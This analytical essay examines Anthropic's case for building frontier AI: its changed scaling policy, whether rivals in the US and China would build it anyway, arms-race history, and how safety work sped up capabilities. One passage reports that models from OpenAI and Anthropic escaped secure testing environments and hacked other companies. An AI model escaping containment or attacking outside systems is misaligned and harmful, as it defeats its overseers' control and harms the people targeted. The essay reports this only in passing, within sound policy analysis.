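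He adds that a company can run the safety race from second place or from a tie for first. Amodei partly agrees, writing in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though not "quite as powerfully". He doesn't say how much less powerfully, and the answer probably differs between the five parts of the case.

Safety research needs models capable enough to show the dangerous behaviour being studied, and a model a few months behind the best will often do. Anthropic feared in *Core Views* that careful researchers would work only with systems "far behind the frontier", but a company in second place is not far behind. Showing that safety is affordable requires a profitable company, and politicians listen to any large one, so a company doesn't need to lead for either purpose. Being slightly behind would hurt recruiting more, because many researchers want to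 work on the best models. It would also weaken early warning, because the leader is usually the first to see a new danger, though it is also the first to create it.

Karnofsky has a different reason for wanting careful companies in front. Wiblin suggested to him that the most reckless developer might decide the outcome, whatever the others do. Karnofsky replied that if companies with reasonable safeguards control most of the computing power and the best models, their AI systems should usually be able to contain the bad ones, much as the police usually contain criminals despite having to follow more rules. He hopes the less responsible companies stay behind, "because if they're not, then we do have a problem."

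That is a serious argument for leading, but it requires the race that Amodei says he isn't running. If safety depends on careful developers having stronger AI than reckless ones, the careful developers have to build it faster.

### From holding back to leading

Anthropic once treated being near the frontier as a regrettable necessity. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had not been sure it wanted to "kick off a race", and that holding Claude back until after ChatGPT's release had real commercial consequences.

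By March 2023 Anthropic had begun offering Claude to customers, on the grounds that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It wrote in *Core Views* that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also planned to commit to building models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards.

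In *Anthropic*, his notes on that essay, Matuschak found it unpersuasive. He objected that it never discussed the incentives of the company's founders, funders and employees, who would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also objected that it left out how Anthropic's behaviour would affect other laboratories, and whether they would pay any attention to its safety work. Amodei's recruiting story addresses the question about other laboratories. On incentives, he mainly points to Anthropic's record, writing that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz reads the same record as showing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

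Anthropic's reluctance to advance the frontier did not last. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, a critic charges that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier and, according to the critic, never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

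Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

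Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the new policy abandons many previous commitments, including one not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy always had an escape clause in case competitors failed to take similar precautions, but they say Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding. They disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, especially because the Risk Reports and a new public list of safety goals make the company more transparent. They also think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to maintain a promise it will not keep.

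In 2023, Anthropic justified working near the frontier by what it could learn there and by its willingness to hold back. By late 2026, Amodei was relying much more on the company's influence over others, and he wanted limits that would apply to all developers at once. This newer argument gives Anthropic a stronger reason to lead and depends less on it holding back alone.

### What would make Anthropic stop?

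In *Part 2*, Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this means Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI is impossible. That condition is hard to meet, because a company can have grave doubts about its next model without concluding that nobody could ever build a safe one.

*Core Views* came closer to describing what such a belief would involve. Anthropic described a "pessimistic scenario" in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Its job would then be to collect evidence that safety techniques do not work and to warn others. In a slightly less hopeless world, it might support halting AI progress while researchers worked on the problem. But Anthropic warned that a pessimistic world could look like an optimistic one until very powerful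 systems existed. It therefore wrote that it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic world unless it had enough evidence that it was not. Amodei's sentence instead puts the burden of proof on showing danger.

Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that no level of capability would by itself make him pause. If he had a strong case that a very powerful AI was not trying to take over, he would see no good reason to stop. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would refuse to be part of it and switch to safety research. In cases between these two, he would ask what a pause could achieve. It might persuade governments and rivals to act, or they might laugh at the "safety doomers" and continue.

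Karnofsky expects AI developers to spend a long time in a "grey zone", unable to show that their models are safe or to convince the world that the models are dangerous. Anthropic has already been in this position. In May 2025 it turned on stronger protections against misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The main worry was that a model might help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. Nine months later, after extensive work, including a randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

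The July 2026 policy makes stopping in the grey zone less likely. A careful company has little reason to stay in the race if nobody can build safe AI, but if Anthropic merely can't make its next model safe at its rivals' pace, its argument about collective action gives it a reason to continue. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

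The people at Anthropic who would have to conclude that it should stop its frontier work have reasons to avoid that conclusion. Under the company's old Responsible Scaling Policy, a finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced a very expensive pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. People would face even more pressure to avoid a finding that would end its frontier work altogether.

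### Carlsmith's half-defence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying the risk that AI systems will seek power. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he defends the company's existence but rejects much of what might make its work sound reassuring.

He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. Frontier companies are well placed to share alignment research on the strongest models, demonstrate alarming behaviour, support regulation and pauses, and "freak out" publicly at the right moment, and he considers Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. When he imagines today's AI industry without Anthropic, he feels worse about it. He notes that this comparison can mislead, because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else, perhaps safety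 work at other organisations. He also distrusts any argument that relies on Anthropic acting well when doing so would cripple its business.

Carlsmith is much gloomier than Amodei about the danger itself. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and he believes that Anthropic itself could cause the disaster. He thinks no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He describes the best available plan as getting lucky or having weaker AI systems solve the alignment problem. Those systems might be unreliable or even hostile, and they would have to make huge scientific progress quickly. Researchers could not learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most. He thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

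One reader commented that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the arguments differently. Carlsmith's position is at least consistent, since someone can believe that no company should be allowed to do this work and also that one of the companies doing it reduces the danger. He admits that he is less sure of the second belief than he would like.

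Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for building superintelligence with today's understanding of safety is that someone else might build it anyway. He does not accept medical and economic benefits as a justification.

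## Would others build it anyway, and would that justify building it?

Builders of frontier models often say that if they stopped, somebody else would soon build the same thing. The usual name for this claim is replaceability. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei used a strong version of it to explain why he thought that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". His argument runs as follows:

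1. The recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. Its creation was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor.
2. If one company does not build it, others will do so "nearly as fast".
3. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going.
4. Nobody could persuade those countries to stop, because the technology is worth so much to them and there is no good way to enforce an agreement.

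He published this in January 2026, eight months before he called on the whole industry to slow down.

The remark about the transistor doesn't establish how soon others would build powerful AI, and whether building it first is justified depends on that. Even if powerful AI were certain to arrive by 2100, a company that built it in 2027 could still have deprived the world of seventy years to prepare.

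Timing is also only part of the defence. People who say "someone else would build it" usually mean three things:

- Others would build much the same systems soon afterwards.
- Those others would take less care.
- One developer's participation changes neither of these facts.

Anthropic's "calculated bet" is that its participation makes AI safer, so it can't also argue that participating does no harm because it changes nothing. The bet depends on Anthropic having a large effect on how careful the industry is and a small one on how fast it moves.

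### How far behind are the others?

The evidence on timing is strongest for American rivals. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). So within about two months, at least three American companies besides Anthropic had models ranked above it. The rankings don't show exactly how many months separate first place from second, but it can't be many. If Anthropic had shut down that summer, progress at the frontier would hardly have paused.

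Chinese developers are further back. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in its April 2026 evaluation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December.

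Evidence from 2026 was mixed on whether the gap between Chinese and American models had almost disappeared. When Kimi K3 came out, it beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models at building the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it trailed the best American models on harder hacking tests run by the British and American governments. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In tests on 41 real software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, so it doesn't show that the model lagged as badly at everything else.

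The other result came from Bloomberg Intelligence, whose analyst Robert Lea found that Chinese models trailed by only 3% on a set of tests called LiveBench, down from 15% earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic. A gap in scores is hard to convert into months, though, because models tend to score close together on any test they have nearly mastered.

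By late November the Chinese models seemed to be falling further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model at 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Part of that difference came from a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the index. The article estimated that the Chinese models' lag could grow to about nine months, from between three and six.

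These figures compare models that the public can use, and Chinese companies release their models faster. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that Z.ai releases a finished model within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. The American companies spend much of that time on testing, and they very likely have far better models in-house than the Chinese companies do. The gap between the best models on each side is therefore probably wider than the gap between the best public ones.

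### How much do the followers owe to the leaders?

All these measurements come from a world in which the leaders exist, so they show how quickly others can follow but not how quickly those others would have made the same progress alone.

The followers have far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. The essay considers three ways a company could make up for having fewer chips. It could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train its models on the output of the leaders' models, which is loosely called distillation.

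Followers have no advantage in invention, because testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power and the richest companies can hire the best people. Most of the notable advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

Copying does more to help rivals catch up. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months, some trained with several times less computing power. Learning that something is possible can be enough to persuade a rival to invest in it. But the leaders also copy ideas from their rivals, and turning a copied idea into a trained model still takes months.

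Distillation helps followers the most. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it lets them match a leader's broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Distillation doesn't take much data. Researchers have distilled one strong Chinese model with about 4 billion tokens (fragments of text), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The Korea Times reported that on 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models this way.

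Lambert thinks the Chinese companies keep up more through skilled staff and early releases than through distillation. Z.ai attributes the gains in its GLM-5.3 model to giving it many more practice tasks to learn from by trial and error, and a company can't simply copy the systems needed to run such training. But in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Mowshowitz describes the previous version as distilled from Claude. Both could be partly right, since GLM-5.3 is the same underlying model with a lot of extra training. Even if Lambert is right, Z.ai may have had American help, because American data companies have been selling practice tasks to Chinese developers.

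Amodei's argument covers both Anthropic staying out and every American company stopping, but the claim that others would build it "nearly as fast" is well supported in the first case and much less so in the second. If Anthropic alone had stayed out, Chinese companies could still have learned from OpenAI and Google, so their progress might have changed little. If every American company stopped, Chinese companies would lose their main source of methods and of models to imitate. They would very probably still build it, but we can't infer much from a seven-month lag about how long they would then take.

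The claim that others would build advanced AI anyway was also weaker when the companies first relied on it. In 2015, when Altman wanted someone other than Google to build it first, there were few serious competitors. There are many more in 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

### Would the others be less careful?

Chinese models have so far mostly been less safe than American ones, at least with regard to misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than the American models it tested. GLM-5.2 turned down most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but when testers asked it to develop working attacks on ten software flaws, it never refused. It is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

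Safety practices are improving a little. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the biology questions than other Chinese models did. Z.ai let selected security partners examine GLM-5.3 before a wider release, and it says it monitors requests on its own service. Lambert credits the company for these steps but thinks they barely matter once the weights are public.

The difference is harder to establish between Anthropic and its American rivals. According to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from secure testing environments and hacked other companies. OpenAI paused some of its frontier work after its own incident. Neither company has a clean record, though a customer might still have good reasons to think one is more careful than the other.

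A careful developer can also achieve only so much if nobody knows how to control the system. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that his company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes both. If they're right, replacing a careless developer with a careful one helps reduce the risks of hacking and biological weapons now, but may help much less later.

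### The entente strategy and the lead as a buffer

In 2024 Amodei proposed an entente strategy for dealing with China, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making machines away from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same deal than by competing.

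By January 2026 Amodei had added a second use for the lead. He wrote that denying authoritarian states chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. If American models were seven months ahead, American developers could use four of those months for extra testing and still be three months ahead.

The seven-month lead is the one American developers as a group have over Chinese ones, so a single company can't rely on it to slow down alone. If Anthropic alone spent four months on testing, OpenAI or Google would overtake it. That's why Amodei wants industry standards and regulation to cover all the companies in the democracies at once. Once the group has used up its lead, it has to rebuild it or accept a tie.

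The plan is hard to reconcile with his claim that powerful AI almost emerges by itself. Powerful AI needs huge numbers of scarce chips, made with machines that only a few companies can supply, so it is unusually easy to hold back. His case that slowing down is untenable therefore rests on politics, because he doubts that governments would agree to slow down or could make each other comply.

Amodei thinks export controls "appear to mostly just work", and events in the autumn of 2026 gave him some support. Tom's Hardware reported that after the United States tightened its rules on renting out chips in Asian countries outside China, Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases and data centres in the region had unused capacity. Lea, however, argues from China's high test scores that Chinese companies are learning to get more out of the hardware they have, and he doubts that the American advantage will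 last. DeepSeek is already moving to Huawei chips. Epoch AI expected the gap to stay roughly the same or grow for two or three years, and then to depend on smuggling, rented computing power and how fast China's own chip industry catches up.

These views are compatible if the controls create a temporary lead but not a permanent one. In that case, the strategy makes AI safer only if somebody uses that lead to work on safety.

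### A race that nobody wins

The physicist Max Tegmark, whose research group at MIT works on AI safety, published a reply to the entente strategy in 2024. He argued that the race to AGI is a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either one finishes, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He also argued that if the West tries to win, China will too, and both will cut corners.

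A little algebra shows where he and Amodei part. Let *q* be the chance that whoever builds the system first keeps control of it. Let *W* be the value to the United States of a controlled system in American hands, *L* the value of one in Chinese hands, and *D* the value of a system that nobody controls. Winning the race is then worth *qW* + (1 − *q*)*D*, and losing it is worth *qL* + (1 − *q*)*D*. The advantage of winning is the difference between them:

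*q*(*W* − *L*).

If *q* is 90%, winning matters almost as much as it would in an ordinary arms race. If *q* is 5%, winning matters only a twentieth as much, and the United States has far more to gain from preventing anyone from finishing. A frantic race also lowers *q*. Amodei thinks *q* can be high and that a comfortable lead would raise it, while Tegmark thinks it is low and that nobody will solve the problem in time by "scaling quickly".

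Some people fear a permanent worldwide dictatorship almost as much as extinction. For them, *L* is about as bad as *D*, so winning may look worthwhile even when *q* is modest. Tegmark answers that it would still make no sense for anyone, including China, to build a system they have no convincing plan to control.

He proposes that each country set safety standards for AI as it does for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell any AI they had shown to be controllable, which he calls "tool AI", but would have to hold back AGI until they had quantitative evidence that it was safe. He expects China to do the same out of self-interest, since an uncontrollable machine threatens the Communist Party as much as anyone. The two powers could then press the rest of the world to follow.

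This plan needs both governments to believe in the danger. It also needs a way to check that neither is cheating and a clear line between tools and AGI. A highly capable assistant might pass as a tool and still help somebody build the forbidden system. But Amodei's plan has a similar weakness, because it needs a government willing to give up part of its lead for the sake of caution.

### What the two governments said

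In September 2026 the American government showed little interest in using its lead over China to pause AI development. "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. Axios reported that he said this on the day Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

President Donald Trump took the same position five days later, after Amodei had called for a slowdown. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He conceded that some guardrails were possible but named none. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, also accepted the need for "some guardrails" but insisted that the country keep its edge. The Straits Times reported that officials who wanted stronger safety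 measures were privately in conflict with others who feared that regulation would hold back innovation.

Chinese state media treated Amodei's proposal as an attack. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes an editorial in the state-backed Global Times that called his essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at curbing China's development. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry accused him of fearmongering. Amodei had asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales and written that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world."

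Some of the Chinese criticism was propaganda. Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026) presented Amodei's warning and Trump's dismissal of it as parts of a single American effort to contain China, although the two men contradicted each other. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang made a better point, repeated in The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*: Amodei concedes that slowing AI worldwide would eventually need China's cooperation, yet he wants to restrict China's chips and widen the American lead. One can defend this as bargaining from strength, but it gives Beijing an obvious reason to doubt that the bargain would be fair.

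Bessent's prediction that China won't pause remains untested. The Trump administration had rejected limits on American companies, so China had no offer of mutual restraint to accept or refuse. Meanwhile, China's leader, Xi Jinping, was calling for global rules on AI based on consensus. Making that call commits him to little, so it is weak evidence of whether he would let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

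### Szilárd and Ellsberg

Scientists have twice helped start a crash programme because they feared a dictatorship was ahead, and found out later that it wasn't. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, tells both stories as a warning to people who work on AI risk.

The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years because he feared what it could do. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Franklin Roosevelt to start an atomic programme, since German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom and might give Hitler the bomb. The Manhattan Project followed, but in June 1942, six months before Szilárd and Enrico Fermi produced their first chain reaction in Chicago, the German leadership decided against a serious effort. They rejected it because it would have taken too long to affect the war and Germany needed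 the materials and workers elsewhere.

In the late 1950s, Daniel Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. Secret estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 and could use them to destroy America's bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks on how to deter such an attack. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, compared with about forty for the United States.

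That number also changed Ellsberg's view of Soviet intentions. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted of turning out missiles like sausages but had passed up his only chance to build a force that could win by striking first. Ellsberg concluded that the idea of a Soviet plan for world conquest, on which he had based his work, was probably wrong.

Belfield thinks that fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, and that the "missile gap" brought large missile forces forward by about five years. Both figures are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. He also notes that the Soviet Union tested its own bomb only four years after the war because its spies had taken so much from the Manhattan Project. American work sped up the Soviet program, and leading AI companies may be speeding up their followers in a similar way through distillation.

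The obvious objection is that this argument relies on hindsight. In 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and being wrong would have been disastrous. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew. Readers also pointed out that he had chosen two cases that fit his warning, and that governments sometimes underestimate their rivals instead. American officials, for example, had expected the Soviet bomb to take ten years. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and made no claim about which mistake is more common.

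China's position in 2026 differs from Germany's in 1942. American officials can download and test Chinese models, which they find are less than a year behind American ones. Chinese developers' intentions are harder to measure. A company that sells cheap, capable models may not be rushing towards superintelligence, and Epoch AI raises the possibility that American and Chinese developers aren't racing towards the same thing. Belfield suggests looking for evidence by tracking large purchases of computing power and noticing when leading researchers stop publishing. He and a co-author made the same case in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, which warns against build-ups that don't match the threat a country really faces.

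Both programmes continued after the original mistakes came to light, which is more troubling than the mistakes themselves. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no bomb programme, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project because his reason for joining it had gone. He was the only scientist to do so, and officials threatened him with deportation if he told his colleagues why. The United States didn't slow its missile programme after 1961 either. Once people have built careers and organisations around a race, learning that there is no rival may not stop them.

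### If it is true, does it excuse taking part?

Even if others would build the same systems within months and with less care, as the builders say, it doesn't follow that building them is acceptable. A burglar can't defend himself by proving that another burglar was on the way. The householder would have lost the same things either way, but still has a complaint against the burglar who took them.

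One objection is that if everybody reasons this way, they create the race they are responding to. Suppose the leaders of four companies would all prefer that nobody build superintelligence yet, but each expects the other three to build it and so joins in. All four are right about their rivals, but only because their rivals reasoned the same way. One commenter on *Are you really in a race?* concluded from it that AI developers should not excuse their work by assuming that others are probably even closer, and Belfield agreed.

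This objection shows that each company has a duty to look for a way to end the race, but not that any one of them should stop alone, since three would still be left. A company can promise to stop if the others do, support laws that bind everyone, and make its own conduct easy to check. OpenAI attempted this with its old promise to help a careful rival that was close to success.

The objection is weaker when some builders don't share the fear of AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips the others use, dismisses the risks as overblown. A developer who agrees with him would build AI regardless of what the worried companies did, so only a law could produce the outcome those companies want.

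David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, thinks the companies use each other as an excuse not to slow down. He wrote that they should slow down if their unreleased models frighten them, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he also suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. The worried companies say they want to slow the others, which none of them can do alone. But Sacks is right that each company remains free to stop, so competition does not leave it with no choice.

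Consent raises a different problem. Coxon accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", and Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Surgeons may offer patients an operation with that risk, but they need the patient's consent. Nobody has asked the eight billion people at risk from AI. The argument that others would build it anyway doesn't answer this objection, because people don't consent to a danger just because they would probably face it from somebody else.

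A defender can say that nobody could get everyone's agreement, and that holding AI back also harms people without their consent, because some would die of diseases it might have cured. Elected governments usually decide on the public's behalf about risks to a whole society, and the American government has in a sense done so by refusing to slow down. But that's a poor kind of consent, because Trump has called the danger "a hoax", and someone who denies that a risk exists can hardly have weighed it for others. People in other countries also had no vote.

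The best defence is to concede most of this and argue that, although building frontier AI does wrong people by exposing them to a grave risk, a careful company should do it anyway because the alternative is worse. Amodei comes close to this when he writes that taking time to build AI safely is "in genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead. Carlsmith holds another version of this view, that no company should be allowed to do this work, though one of them may be reducing the danger.

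A company that defends its work as the lesser evil has to meet stricter conditions than one that says only that somebody else would do it. Its work has to make the outcome better, so it cannot also say that its participation makes no difference. There must be no less harmful way to get the same result. If the greater evil turns out not to exist, the company has to stop, as Rotblat did. It also has to take into account any help its models give to the rivals it fears, since that help makes the greater evil more likely.

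Outsiders can partly check a company's claim that it builds AI only because others would by looking at how it lobbies. Such a company should support rules that also restrain its competitors, unless the rules are bad. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, has accused the industry of saying one thing and paying its lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, Axios reported. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and federal oversight. The group also wants tighter controls on advanced chips, which is why Global Times cites the donation as evidence against Anthropic.

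## How could a safety-focused company speed up the race?

A company that defends frontier AI as the lesser evil has to count the harm it does by joining in. Critics of Anthropic say that the company, or the people who founded it, hastened the race in six ways:

- They published technical results that helped every developer make stronger models.
- They gave OpenAI and Google one more competitor at the frontier.
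- They drew money, skilled people and chips into the field.
- They made the whole enterprise look respectable.
- They gave conscientious staff a moral reason to stay ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify.
- They distrust the rivals with whom they would have to agree on a slowdown.

Records of particular events support the first two charges. The evidence for the other four is mostly testimony and inference, and nobody has measured how much any of the six shortened the time to powerful AI.

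### Scaling laws, GPT-3 and human feedback

The technical charge concerns work that Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI before they started Anthropic. Some critics in the AI safety community argue that the founders were already "moderate accelerationists" then, because they made language models far more capable in the name of making them safe.

In 2017 Amodei, Legg, Paul Christiano and three colleagues showed that an AI could learn a task from people's judgements about which of two short clips of its behaviour was better. Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. It took little human effort, since people had to judge less than 1% of what the AI did. Amodei then wanted to try it on language. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that this needed a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values". No such model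 existed, so a safety project became a reason to build bigger language models.

In January 2020 Amodei and three other future founders of Anthropic were among the researchers who published "scaling laws" for these models. They measured a model's loss, which is a score for how badly it predicts the next word, and found that it fell smoothly as they used more computing power, *C*:

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05).

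Ten times the computing power cut the loss by about 11%. This pattern held over such a wide range that a company could forecast the gain from a much bigger model before paying for it.

OpenAI applied the forecast with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train it on all ten thousand chips of a supercomputer Microsoft was about to deliver, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues preferred to grow the models in smaller, more predictable steps. Amodei argued that scaling up as fast as possible and then holding back the release would give OpenAI a lead and time to make the model safe. He later proposed that democracies use a lead in much the same way.

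OpenAI held GPT-3 back only briefly before offering it to outside developers in June 2020, and competitors could learn from the published paper what had worked. According to Hao, DeepMind put more resources into large language models because of GPT-3, and researchers at Google and Meta asked their managers to do the same. The managers mostly refused until ChatGPT came out more than two years later. Chinese companies treated large models as one interesting line of research among several.

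GPT-3 convinced researchers, and ChatGPT later attracted large investments. OpenAI released ChatGPT after Amodei's group had left, but the group had helped develop both GPT-3, from which ChatGPT descended, and the method of training with human feedback that OpenAI used to make it.

Hao's reporting counts against the usual reply that somebody else would have done all this soon afterwards. She concludes that no other company, in China or in Silicon Valley, was willing to spend such sums on scaling before ChatGPT showed that it could pay off. Some critics guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but that estimate includes the work of many people who never joined Anthropic, among them Sutskever, Brockman and Altman, who all backed the plan for GPT-3.

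OpenAI's leaders and some safety researchers also argued for scaling early. If developers held back while chips kept improving, somebody could later use all the accumulated hardware at once, and AI would leap ahead with little warning. Scaling early would use up this "hardware overhang" and keep progress gradual. The argument assumes that the supply of chips grows at the same pace regardless of demand for AI. But that demand led companies to make more chips, and Altman himself sought huge investments in new chip factories once chips became scarce.

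This history is also limited evidence. The critics who tell it admit they leave out much of what these researchers did for safety, and an early Anthropic employee who rejects their account considers Hao unreliable on the company. More importantly, nearly all of it happened at OpenAI. It is a reason to doubt the founders' judgement about when building AI helps safety, but it doesn't show that founding Anthropic made anything worse.

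After 2021 Anthropic partly closed this route by mostly not publishing its capabilities research, but its safety research can still advance capabilities. In 2022 it introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly from the ratings of another AI that follows written principles. This gives developers more control over a model's values, but it also replaces expensive human labour. Rivals also distil Claude by training their own models on its outputs, though they could use OpenAI's or Google's models instead.

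### ChatGPT and the chatbot Anthropic kept back

The best evidence that Anthropic hurried a rival comes from the autumn of 2022. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic a year later that rumours had spread inside OpenAI about a chatbot Anthropic was developing. In November 2022, OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch their own chatbot within weeks. Kevin Roose of The New York Times had already reported that some OpenAI executives feared rivals would upstage them. He also gave a second motive for the launch, collecting feedback to help improve GPT-4.

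The rumour was true. Anthropic was then holding back the first version of Claude. If the reports are right, OpenAI reacted to a product that Anthropic had not released, so Anthropic's restraint did not prevent pressure to race. Staff move between these companies and talk to each other, so a company may not be able to build a frontier model without its rivals finding out.

According to Roose, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 and some chatbots early in 2023, so the hurry probably brought the first hugely popular chatbot forward by only a few months. ChatGPT ran on a model that OpenAI already had, so releasing it early didn't by itself make AI more capable. But it set off the "code red" at Google and the spending that followed everywhere else a few months earlier than they might otherwise have come. Google also had unreleased chatbots, so OpenAI had a competitor to fear even without Anthropic.

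By 2024 Anthropic was no longer holding back. In March it released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat competing models on most of the common tests. This surprised people who thought the company had promised not to push the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors, had reportedly believed that avoiding this was an explicit policy. Some employees answered that it had been a general strategy for a time, but never a commitment.

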